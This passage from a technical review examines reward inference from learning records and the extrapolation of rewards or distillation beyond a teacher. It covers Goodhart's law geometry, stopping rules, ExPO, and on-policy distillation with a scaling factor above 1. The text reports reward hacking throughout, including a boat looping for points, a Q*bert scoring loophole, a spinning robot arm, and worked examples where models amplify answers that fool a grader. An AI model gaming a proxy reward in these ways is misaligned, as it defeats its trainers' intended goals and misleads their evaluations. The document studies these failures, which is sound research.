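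A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per step, Reg(T)/T, shrinks towards zero.

An observer can find such a learner's best action by always guessing the last action the learner took. The guesses stay one step behind the learner's choices, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most the learner's regret plus 1. With several states, the observer does this separately for each, and the total shortfall exceeds the learner's regret by at most 1 per state.

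The rest of the reward may never be recoverable, as with the learner that only ever takes the best action. If there are four actions, its record fits a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others, but it also fits a reward of ¼ for every action. As lists of four numbers, these two rewards are about 0.87 apart, so any estimate must be at least 0.43 from one of them, however long the observer watches. This is a problem for reward extrapolation, because the new agent may well need to know how the actions the learner never took compare.

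Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other learner is more informative because it never stops making mistakes. It takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βR̂ₜ(a)), where R̂ₜ is its current estimate of the reward and β controls how strongly it favours the better actions. Its estimates approach R\* quickly enough that their average error shrinks towards zero. The observer records the frequency p(a) of each action and estimates

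R(a) = (1/β)(ln p(a) − average of ln p) + constant

If the learner takes three actions 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and β = 1, the most common action is worth ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25 more than the second, which is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than the third. As long as no action becomes vanishingly rare, the observer's total error grows at most in proportion to √(T log T) when the learner's grows in proportion to √T, so the observer's average error per step shrinks towards zero. This guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every action, which could take a long time if there are many.

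A learner that keeps making mistakes at a steady rate reveals more about its reward than one that quickly finds the best action and sticks to it. With several states, the guarantee is for the Q-values, and the observer has to assume their sum in each state. That sum is one number per state, much like the values of v that Cao and colleagues found could not be recovered from behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees hold when error is measured as the difference between the policies that the two rewards imply.

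They call R\* the ground-truth reward, but it is the reward the learner receives, which for the boat is the score. An observer of a no-regret boat could confirm that looping is best, and an observer of a boat that kept making mistakes could estimate how much better it is than the alternatives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* also takes the reward to be whatever the agent receives at each step. Like LOGEL's error bound, these guarantees cover only the estimation error.

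### Changing the environment

Two objectives that lead to the same behavior in one environment may lead to different behavior in another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity concerns only the units and zero point of the reward, and it never goes away. Experimental ambiguity arises when the observer has not seen the agent in a situation that would tell the objectives apart.

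In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y that the agent can pass on its way has a smaller reward. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too. A further arrangement shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

If the experimenter can freely change the effects of actions, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. It then gives the agent a choice in every other state between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Each choice halves the range of possible values for that state, and one environment can test all the states at once. For 100 states and a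 precision of 0.01, the method needs about 20 environments. By contrast, when they simulated 10-by-10 mazes with a top reward of 10, the best estimate they got from any single maze was off by more than 5 in at least one state.

For an agent with an entropy bonus, Cao and colleagues show that two environments, or two discount factors, are usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The observer may not need two agents, since *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests watching one expert adapt as its environment changes. This resembles a learning record with an interruption in the middle.

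Some environments are much more useful than others, depending on which combinations of features their trajectories can produce. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grid worlds with the same features in different layouts. Feedback in one recovers a reward that works in both, while even unlimited feedback in the other leaves a reward that may fail in the first. The boat's first four trajectories were uninformative because c and h rose together. A course with its targets well away from the racing line would have separated c from h much sooner.

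These results concern agents that are optimal, or nearly so, in each environment. With a learner, it also matters whether training continues after the change. Suppose the experimenter moves the targets from the lagoon to a harbour. If training continues, and the boat explores enough to find the targets, it will eventually go to the harbour because the points are there. This move is evidence about the training reward, even if the boat first circled the empty lagoon for a long time.

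If training stops before the targets move, the boat's behaviour is evidence about its own aim. An observer who lets training continue and sees only the final behaviour could mistake an aim the extra training produced for one the boat always had. The boat may also lack the skill to succeed in the new setting, and running aground on the way to the harbour would not show what it was aiming for. The CoinRun agents were easier to interpret because they kept their skills when the coin moved.

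The skilful trainer who wanted the targets hit and the careless one who wanted the race finished wrote the same scoring rule, so moving the targets does not distinguish them. The observer would need evidence of the trainer's reaction, such as the trainer's comparison of two of the boat's trajectories. A learning record might happen to contain such evidence. If the trainer noticed the boat circling and rewrote the scoring rule halfway through training, the boat would eventually leave a lagoon that was still full of targets, and the observer could reasonably suspect that someone had objected to the circling.

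## Why optimising past the best trajectory can enlarge a proxy's flaws

Most observers never see a trainer rewrite the scoring rule. They infer a reward from the learning record and train a new agent on it. When that agent optimises the inferred reward beyond the learner's best trajectory, it can go wrong for two reasons. The observer may have misjudged the training reward (estimation error), or the trainer may have written the wrong reward (inherited error).

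### One guarantee, two readings

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove a theorem about when a new agent will beat its demonstrator. They write the inferred reward as a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s), with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The true reward differs from it by an error ε(s) in each state. Let π\* be the best policy under the true reward, π̂ the new agent's policy, and J(D) the average return of the demonstrations, with all returns measured by the true reward. The new agent is certain to beat that average if

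J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between π\* and π̂ in the discounted total of any one feature.

The proof bounds how far the new agent can fall short of π\*. The difference between their features can lower the new agent's return by at most ε_Φ, because the weights add up to no more than 1. The error can overstate one policy's reward and understate the other's by at most ‖ε‖∞ each per step, which comes to at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) over all discounted steps. If the demonstrator falls short of π\* by more than the sum of these two amounts, the new agent must be better than the demonstrator. The same argument works with the best demonstration in place of the average.

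Suppose γ is 0.9, the best policy would earn 8, the demonstrations average 5, and ε_Φ is 0.5. The condition becomes 3 > 0.5 + 20‖ε‖∞, so it holds as long as the largest error is below 0.125. The condition is harder to meet when the demonstrations are better, and if they averaged 7.5, even a perfect reward would give no guarantee.

If "true reward" means the training reward, the only error is estimation error, which shrinks as the observer gets more and better data. With an accurate reward, ordinary reinforcement learning can also make ε_Φ small. The observer can therefore beat a learner that stopped well short of its maximum. The D-REX experiments fit this reading. Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from PPO agents partly trained on each task's own reward, and the new agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, the return rose from 188 to 973. As in the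 T-REX experiments, the researchers scored the new agents on that same reward, so inherited error did not affect the scores.

If "true reward" means the intended goal, the error has two parts:

ε(s) = [intended(s) − training(s)] + [training(s) − inferred(s)]

Unlimited data can bring the second bracket to zero, but it does nothing to the first. The parcel robot whose trainer meant to reward deliveries with 1 and penalise breakages with 4, but forgot the penalty, shows how large the first can be. Suppose the robot can make at most one delivery and one breakage per step. An observer who recovers the training reward perfectly is still wrong by 4 wherever something breaks, and with γ at 0.9 the error term comes to 80. The best conceivable return under the intended goal is 10 and the worst is −40, so no demonstrator can fall short by more than 50. The guarantee never applies, however bad the demonstrations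 were. (An intermediate line of the proof uses only the range of the error, which would cut 80 to 40. Even then, the demonstrator would have to break something in more than three steps out of four.)

Even without a guarantee, the new robot might not do worse. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it includes errors in states that the two robots might never enter. In a house with wide corridors, for example, faster deliveries might not break anything.

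The two readings can lead to opposite judgments of the same agent, as with T-REX's trick in Q\*bert. In the same game, the D-REX agent exploited a loophole that allows nearly infinite points. It averaged 22,544, while the best demonstration scored 850.

### What extrapolation corrects

Extrapolation often helps with the intended goal, at least for a while. A learner earns less reward than it could, partly because it acts noisily and partly because it hasn't finished learning, and extrapolation can correct both.

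If a task has ten decisions in a row, and a learner makes the right choice at each one 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random among three wrong ones, it will complete the task correctly in only 2.8 per cent of attempts. But its mistakes are scattered, so the right choice is the most common at every step, and an agent that always made the most common choice would succeed every time. Brown and colleagues mention a mild form of this effect in plain imitation, where a copied policy can do slightly better than a demonstrator whose mistakes are roughly random. The correction depends on the mistakes being scattered. If the learner made the same wrong choice at the fourth decision 60 per cent of the time, an agent that followed the majority would make that mistake every time.

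Unfinished learning is the case of the novice driver, where an agent trained on the inferred reward carries on from her best lap.

In both cases, the same things count as mistakes under the proxy and the intended goal, so the early gains on the proxy are also gains on the goal. Someone who checked the new agent at this stage would have good reason to keep optimising.

### Where the two rewards part

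The idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target is known as Goodhart's law. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation of why optimising a proxy can first help and then hurt. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure η, a list of how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. The return is then a simple product:

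J(π) = η·R

Each reward is therefore a direction in the space of these lists, and a policy's return depends on how far its list lies along that direction. The lists that policies can produce fill a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners come from policies with no randomness.

Karwowski and colleagues consider steepest ascent, which always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. They expect most training methods to follow roughly this path. Inside the solid, the path runs parallel to the proxy's direction, and if the proxy and the intended goal are less than 90 degrees apart, the goal's return rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face it cannot cross, so it turns and follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. The intended goal's return may then keep rising or start to fall.

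Suppose another parcel robot earns 2 points for each parcel and 1 for each short cut through someone's living room, because its trainer took short cuts as a sign of speed. What the trainer wants is worth 2 per parcel and −1 per short cut. The robot can deliver at most 10 parcels a day and take at most 20 short cuts. If these two totals were all there was to a policy, steepest ascent from zero would go like this:

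| Point on the path | Parcels | Short cuts | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery limit | 10 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Highest proxy return | 10 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Until the robot reaches its delivery limit, every gain on the proxy brings a gain on the goal. After that, only more short cuts can raise the proxy. If the record ended at 8 parcels and 4 short cuts, the observer would have seen only steady improvement on both the proxy and the goal. Parcels and short cuts would also have risen together throughout, as progress round the course and targets hit did in the early boat race.

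The goal can fall along a face only if the angle between the proxy and the goal is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. In this example, the two angles are 53 and 27 degrees for the face at 10 parcels, so a fall is possible. A proxy close to the goal is less likely to cause one. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gained per unit of movement never increases along the path. As training goes on, the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to each new face gets smaller, which raises the risk of a fall.

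They looked for such falls in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. They made each proxy by blending a random true reward with a second random reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases. In the rest, it was highest when the proxy was fully optimised, so even a flawed proxy is often safe to maximise. But people don't design rewards this way, so the figure is weak evidence of how often their proxies fail.

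### Knowing when to stop

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping before any fall. Suppose the trainer knows that the angle between the proxy and the intended goal is at most θ. Training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

Here J₁ is the proxy return and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's direction, counting only the part that can distinguish one policy from another. The left side is the proxy return the next step gains per unit of change in behaviour. When it is low, behaviour changes a lot for little gain. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the return under some reward function within θ of the proxy would fall at that step if and only if the inequality holds.

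The parcel robot's proxy has a length of √5, or about 2.24. Up to the delivery limit, each unit of change adds 2.24 points to the proxy return, and beyond the limit it adds 1. With θ at 53 degrees, the threshold is 1.79, so training stops at the limit, where the intended return peaks at 15. A trainer who thought θ was at most 20 degrees would set the threshold at 0.76, and training would continue until the intended return fell back to zero.

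In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of true return on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ would fall, even if most would keep rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small. Another method from the same paper looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across the rewards within θ, which avoids depending on one training path but still requires θ.

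An observer of a learning record may be able to bound the angle between the inferred reward and the training reward, for example by checking how much the rewards that fit the record disagree. This does not bound the angle between the training reward and the intended goal, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating with a separate, possibly expensive, evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement. If θ is too low, the rule does no better than unrestricted training in the worst case.

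### Accurate on the record and wrong beyond it

Estimation error can also grow under optimisation, even when the inferred reward looks very accurate on the data, because selecting by an imperfect score favours whatever the score overrates. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the prize. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and a grader's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about zero across all the answers, but the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 2.5.

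Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts preferences well but trains bad agents. In their main experiments, they generated the preference labels from the true reward, so these failures came entirely from estimation error.

Their reaching robot, which spun its arm instead of reaching for the target, shows how a tiny error becomes a large one. In the training data, states in which the arm moved fast happened to have slightly higher rewards, and the network learned a slight preference for speed. Suppose the learned reward was minus the distance to the target plus 0.02 times the speed. If the distance is at most 1 and speeds in the data run from 0 to 5, speed adds at most 0.1 to the reward, so it changes the order of few pairs. But an arm spinning at a speed of 200 gains 4 points per step, while reaching the target would gain it at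 most 1. In the actual experiment, the spinning agent averaged 45 on the learned reward and −43 on the true one.

More comparisons helped in some tasks and hardly at all in others:

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a patient | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Reaching a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

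The figures are the new agents' success rates. In the scratching task, the learned reward ranked 93 per cent of new pairs correctly, but agents trained on it almost never succeeded. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues gave the network another input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement. The existing inputs already contained enough information to determine this, but the network had evidently relied on simpler cues.

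Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably predict which reward would train the better agent. Some networks with 99.5 per cent accuracy trained worse agents than others with 98.5 per cent. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the kind of states it had learned from (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23), but farther from it on the states that agents reached during later training (0.71 against 0.60). Accuracy measures typical errors on recorded behaviour, whereas the guarantee in the D-REX theorem depends on the largest error anywhere.

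Tien and colleagues tried penalising the new agent for straying from the data, using a second network to estimate how unfamiliar its behaviour was. The results got worse, apparently because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too. They also tried collecting new comparisons during training, labelled by the true reward. After 50 rounds, the learned reward's test error was very low, but the agent still performed poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary, and new comparisons remain a sensible way to reduce estimation error because they provide evidence about the states that the old data lacked. Fresh comparisons cannot reduce inherited error if the labels come from the training reward. For example, if an observer used the parcel robot's scoring rule to compare two new days of work, the comparison would again favour short cuts.

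### When the odds go up by a power

Language models provide a case in which the observer can go beyond the learner by a chosen amount. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, have the student write its own answers and train it to maximise

λ E[ln(π_T(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] − KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the student, π_T the teacher and π₀ a reference model. If the teacher was made by training the reference model with reinforcement learning, the two amount to a learning record with two entries. The logarithm is the teacher's implicit reward, and λ is the *scaling factor*, the weight the student's training gives to it. The best possible student is

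π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · (π_T(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^λ

The student stays at the reference model when λ is 0 and reproduces the teacher when λ is 1. When λ is above 1, the student goes beyond the teacher in the direction that training had moved the teacher.

Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer with probability 0.400, a wrong answer with probability 0.599, and an answer that is wrong but fools the grader with probability 0.001. Reinforcement learning multiplies these probabilities by about 2, 0.3 and 20. For λ = 2, the student's probabilities are proportional to the reference probabilities times the squares of these multipliers, which are 4, 0.09 and 400. The products are 1.6, 0.054 and 0.4, which add up to 2.054, so the share of correct answers is 1.6/2.054, or 0.78. The table shows the same calculation for other values of λ.

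| λ | Correct | Wrong | Grader-fooling | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.599 | 0.001 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.999 |

Optimising the student a little past the teacher makes it better than the teacher, but going further makes it worse than the untrained model, even though the grader's acceptance rate rises throughout.

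Each increase of 1 in λ multiplies the ratio of grader-fooling to correct answers by 20/2 = 10. The ratio is 0.025 for the teacher, 0.25 at λ = 2 and 2.5 at λ = 3. Each increase also multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct answers by 0.15. At first, correct answers gain more from the decline in wrong answers than they lose to grader-fooling ones. Once few wrong answers are left, grader-fooling answers can grow only by displacing correct ones. The parcel robot reached the same point when it had no parcels left to deliver.

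The turning point has a simple description. The share of correct answers, p, changes with λ at the rate

dp/dλ = p (ln 2 − average implicit reward)

A correct answer has an implicit reward of ln 2, or 0.69. The student's average implicit reward is 0.40 at λ = 1 and reaches 0.69 at about λ = 1.48. Beyond that, a correct answer's implicit reward is below average, so raising λ further makes correct answers rarer.

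Khalaf and colleagues find the same condition for a related method that samples several answers from a model and picks one, favouring high scores. The true reward changes direction where it is no longer correlated with the proxy score. They also prove that, for a broad class of methods, the true reward changes direction at most once. They state this for any bounded true reward, which seems too general. If the table had a fourth kind of answer that was correct, extremely rare and multiplied even more than the grader-fooling kind, the share of correct answers would eventually rise again, and the true reward would turn a second time. We should expect a single turn when the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, as it does in the table.

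Their procedure for finding the turning point requires true scores for a sample of answers. Someone with only the two models and the grader can compute the last column of the table but cannot fill in the "correct" column.

The calculation uses the exact probabilities of both models, so it has no estimation error and the whole decline comes from the grader's flaw. An observer with only samples would have estimation error as well. There is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 answers from the reference model would include no grader-fooling answer, and the observer then could not calculate the multiplier for such an answer. Raising the multipliers to the power λ also magnifies any error in them. An estimate that is three times too high becomes nine times too high at λ = 2 and 27 times too high at λ = 3.

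The damage depends on the flaw having the largest multiplier. If the grader gave correct and grader-fooling answers the same score, and training reached its optimum, both would have the same multiplier. Grader-fooling answers would then never make up more than 0.25 per cent of the total, and raising λ would only remove wrong answers. So a proxy that sometimes scores bad answers as high as good ones is much less dangerous to extrapolate than one that scores them higher. A reward model that scores confident padding above a short correct answer is an example of the more dangerous kind.

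A trainer can reach the lower rows of the table without setting λ above 1. Training the model again on the same grader, with the first round's result as the new reference model, applies the same multipliers a second time, which is equivalent to λ = 2. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) makes this point about models that generate images and similar data. Repeated rounds concentrate the model on whatever scores highest, which can make it exploit an imperfect reward model more. Keeping a penalty for distance from the original model slows this down.

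The direction of extrapolation may also have little to do with any reward. *RISE* (2026) extrapolates a language model's own recent changes during training. When the researchers removed the phase in which a program checks the model's answers, and extrapolated only the changes that came from the model learning from itself, the model produced text that never finished. The paper concludes that extrapolation is safe only when its direction is grounded in a verifiable reward. This is good advice for avoiding amplifying a learner's stray tendencies, but it would not have helped in the example, where the verifiable reward was a grader that some wrong answers could pass.

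The table describes the best possible student for each λ, which a real training run may not reach. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, show that in this kind of distillation, each update changes the student's score for a token roughly in proportion to the probability that the student already gives it. For a simple choice between making an error and avoiding it, the log-odds of the error move at a rate proportional to

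p(1 − p) × (target log-odds − current log-odds)

where p is the error's current probability. At λ = 3, the grader-fooling answers start with log-odds of −6.9 and have a target of 0.9. The gap of 7.8 is enormous, but p(1 − p) is only 0.001, so the initial push is about 0.008. If the student already gave such answers a tenth of the time, the same gap would produce a push 90 times as strong. Li and colleagues found that the formula was right about the direction and the end point but not about the speed. A short run at λ = 3 might therefore finish with hardly any grader-fooling answers, and anyone who tested the student at that point could easily conclude that a λ of 3 was safe.

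## What happened when language models were pushed beyond their teachers

Since 2024, several groups have tried to push language models further than the training that produced their teachers. Some extrapolate the teacher's weights, and others distil the teacher with a scaling factor λ above 1. Many of these attempts beat the teacher, usually by a small margin, and some failed badly. But nearly all measured success by the standard that the teacher's trainer had rewarded, so they provide a good deal of evidence about estimation error and very little about inherited error.

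### Extrapolating the weights

The earliest method here, ExPO, needs no further training at all. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, started from two versions of one model. The first, with weights θ₀, had learned to follow instructions by copying examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The second, with weights θ₁, had gone on to learn from comparisons between better and worse answers. ExPO continues in the same direction:

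θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

If a weight moved from 0.50 to 0.54 in the second stage and α is 0.5, ExPO sets it to 0.56. For small changes in the weights, α has roughly the same effect as λ − 1 in distillation, because log-probabilities then change almost linearly with the weights.

The justification is a first-order approximation. Let Ω(θ) measure how well a model with weights θ satisfies people's preferences, and let Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀. Then

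Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α∇Ω(θ₁)·Δθ

A small step therefore helps if training stopped while Ω was still rising in that direction. Zheng and colleagues think this is common, partly because training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In their view, the model is like the novice driver and can still improve in the same direction. The approximation doesn't show how large α can be before the step does harm.

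They tried ExPO on twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, choosing α with the help of a reward model that had not been used to train any of them. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The average win rate rose by 4.4 percentage points. But GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, and the average gain was 2.1 points after the test's standard correction for length. InternLM2-20B had the largest raw gain, 10.1 points, which fell to 2.4 after the correction.

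Zheng and colleagues trained several models from the same starting point on different amounts of the same preference data to find out what ExPO was amplifying. The table gives the models' length-corrected win rates in per cent.

| Share of the data | Before ExPO | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

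Applying ExPO to a model trained on 20 per cent of the data produced a better model than training on all of it. But the model trained on 40 per cent gained little, and even a small α made its answers much longer without lasting benefit. The same happened when Zheng and colleagues trained on the 20 per cent sample for longer or with a higher learning rate. They conjecture that these models had learned to write longer answers as a short cut, since the preferred answers in the data averaged 319 tokens and the others 277. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the fully trained model gained more from ExPO than the model trained on 40 per cent.

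It is hard to say which kind of error this was. If GPT-4, which supplied the preference labels, preferred some answers because they were long, then the training reward itself favoured length and ExPO amplified an inherited error. But good answers may also tend to be longer. In that case the models picked up a cue that the labels did not reward for its own sake, and an observer who inferred from the two models that the labels rewarded length would be making an estimation error. The evaluation can't show which happened, because GPT-4 also judged the final answers, and the length correction adjusts for only one of the preferences it might have applied in both labelling and judging.

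ExPO's success also depends on which two models are used. Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolating from a base model through its instruction-tuned version made performance worse, and that extrapolating from one model through another that had been trained separately didn't help. They suspect that in the second case performance peaks somewhere between the two models and is already falling at θ₁.

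### The reward inside on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation works with the model's outputs instead of its weights. The student generates an answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. In older forms of distillation, the student copies the teacher's answers, so it gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

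Nothing in this procedure looks like a reward, but Yang and colleagues show that it contains one. The student π minimises KL(π ‖ π_T), where π_T is the teacher, which is the same as maximising

E[ln π_T(y|x) − ln π(y|x)]

The average is over answers that the student writes. Now take any reference model π₀ and subtract ln π₀(y|x) from both terms, which leaves the difference unchanged:

E[ln(π_T(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] − E[ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

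Ordinary distillation is the objective from the previous section with λ equal to 1, so it is already reinforcement learning on the implicit reward. The trainer's choice of reference model matters at every value of λ except 1, where the reference model cancels out.

A text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token has a reward of its own. In practice, the training credit for a token is

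ln(π_T / π) + (λ − 1) ln(π_T / π₀)

with each probability conditional on the text so far. The first part pulls the student towards the teacher and disappears when the two agree. The second part does not disappear. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3. At λ = 1.25, a student that has already reached 0.6 still gets a credit of 0.25 × ln 2, or about 0.17, so training goes on pushing that token up.

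The implicit reward is a fair reading of the training reward if the teacher came from the reference model by reinforcement learning. Often it didn't. People also distil a large teacher into a small student and use the untrained student as the reference. Write π_B for the large teacher as it was before reinforcement learning. The implicit reward then splits into two parts:

ln(π_T / π₀) = ln(π_T / π_B) + ln(π_B / π₀)

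Only the first part comes from the teacher's reward. The second reflects how a large model's behavior differs from a small one's, and a λ above 1 scales up both. Yang and colleagues tested a correction that uses π_B as the reference instead of the student. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 4-billion-parameter teachers, it improved results on both mathematics and code. This is one of the few cases in this literature where researchers identified a source of estimation error in advance, removed it, and got a better student. The correction requires the observer to have a copy of the teacher from before its training.

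### Two points above the teacher

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then distilled this teacher back into the original model, using values of λ between 0 and 1.5. On four sets of competition problems, the original model averaged 15.4 per cent and the teacher 46.0. Students averaged 46.5 with λ = 1 and 48.0 with λ = 1.25. Yang and colleagues also trained a teacher to write code that passes unit tests. This teacher scored 61.2, and its students scored 60.8 with λ = 1 and 62.1 with λ = 1.25.

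Extrapolating from the two existing models produced a higher mathematics score than a moderate amount of extra training for the teacher. Yang and colleagues gave the teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its score to 46.9, whereas the student reached 48.0 after only 50 steps of distillation. At λ = 1.5, however, training could become unstable and scores could drop. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to tokens with misleadingly large probability ratios. Responses also kept getting longer as λ rose above 1, which they attribute to a known bias of implicit rewards.

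The researchers chose λ = 1.25 using the same benchmarks that produced the headline score of 48.0, so that score is probably slightly too high. They kept this value in later experiments without retuning it. In one of these, a 4-billion-parameter student of a 30-billion-parameter teacher improved from 42.6 to 45.3 but remained below the teacher's 59.7, so a λ above 1 doesn't guarantee that a student will surpass its teacher.

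The two-point gain looks like a correction of the teacher's unfinished learning. However, the benchmarks counted correct answers, which the trainer also rewarded, so the scores can't show whether the student inherited an error in that reward. If the trainer had wanted sound reasoning but checked only the final answer, a student that guessed better than its teacher would have scored higher while moving away from the intended goal. Inherited error is also a poor explanation for the drop at λ = 1.5, because an error in the reward wouldn't lower a score that measures the same thing. Something must have gone wrong between the trainer's reward and the student.

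### Later attempts with the same method

Two later papers used the same method as a baseline for their own methods. *REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) copied the original set-up closely. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried the method on four other pairs of models, using only mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The two code averages weight their benchmarks differently.

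| Experiment | Original model | Teacher | Student, λ = 1 | Student, λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, mathematics | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, code | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Sun and colleagues, mathematics | 17.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, code | 56.8 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| Li and colleagues, R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
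| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Li and colleagues, Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

The mathematics result replicated, but the code result did not. Sun and colleagues found that a λ of 1.5 worked best for code, so 1.25 is not a special value. In all four new pairs, the extrapolated student did worse than its teacher, and on Qwen3-4B it scored 14 points lower than the model it started from.

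Part of the disagreement may come from how much the teacher had learned. Yang and colleagues' mathematics teacher had improved by more than 30 points, so most of the difference between the two models probably had to do with solving problems. Three of Li and colleagues' teachers had improved by only 2.8 to 6 points. Sun and colleagues also stopped training after 50 steps, while Li and colleagues trained for 500, and their extrapolated R1-Distill student peaked by step 150 and then declined. Neither difference fully explains the disagreement. Ordinary distillation at λ = 1 also fell short of the teacher in all four pairs, so extrapolation can't explain the whole shortfall.

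Li and colleagues blame noise. Training estimates the credit at each position from the one token that the student happened to write. When the student matches the teacher, the first part of the credit is zero, and the variance of what remains is

(λ − 1)² Var[ln(π_T / π₀)]

Raising λ from 1.25 to 2 makes this 16 times as large. In their sweep on the R1-Distill pair, accuracy fell from 52.9 per cent at λ = 1 to 46.2 per cent at λ = 2, where only 64 per cent of answers were in the right format. A student could fail in the same way even with a perfect reward, because this kind of noise would make its training too erratic to follow the reward.

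Their own method, RIDE, avoids the sampling. It works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it reads a text. For every layer and position, RIDE sets the student a target beyond the teacher's hidden state h_T, in the direction away from the original model's hidden state h₀:

h\* = h_T + (λ − 1)(h_T − h₀)

With λ = 1.25, the student's average score was 0.3 to 1.1 points above the teacher's in all four pairs. In three of them, this margin was smaller than the typical difference between repeated runs, so it is safer to say that the student matched the teacher. A control experiment on the R1-Distill pair is more informative. A student with no extrapolation scored 54.5, one whose target was shifted the same distance in a random direction scored 55.0, and one whose target was shifted in the direction that reinforcement learning had moved the teacher scored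 56.4. That direction evidently contained useful information about how to get more answers right.

In their ethics statement, Li and colleagues warn that a target beyond the teacher could amplify any biases or errors introduced by reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary distillation would only copy them. They add that the student's safety needs separate testing because it learns from hidden states no model has ever produced. They did not test this, and competition mathematics would have been a poor test of it. If anything, the lower noise makes the warning more important, because a method that follows the teacher's direction more faithfully will also follow a bad direction more faithfully.

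Sun and colleagues kept the sampled tokens but limited the extrapolation for each one. With u = ln(π_T / π), their method REOPD gives a token the scaling factor

λ = 1 + γq, where q = exp(−(eᵘ − u − 1) / τ)

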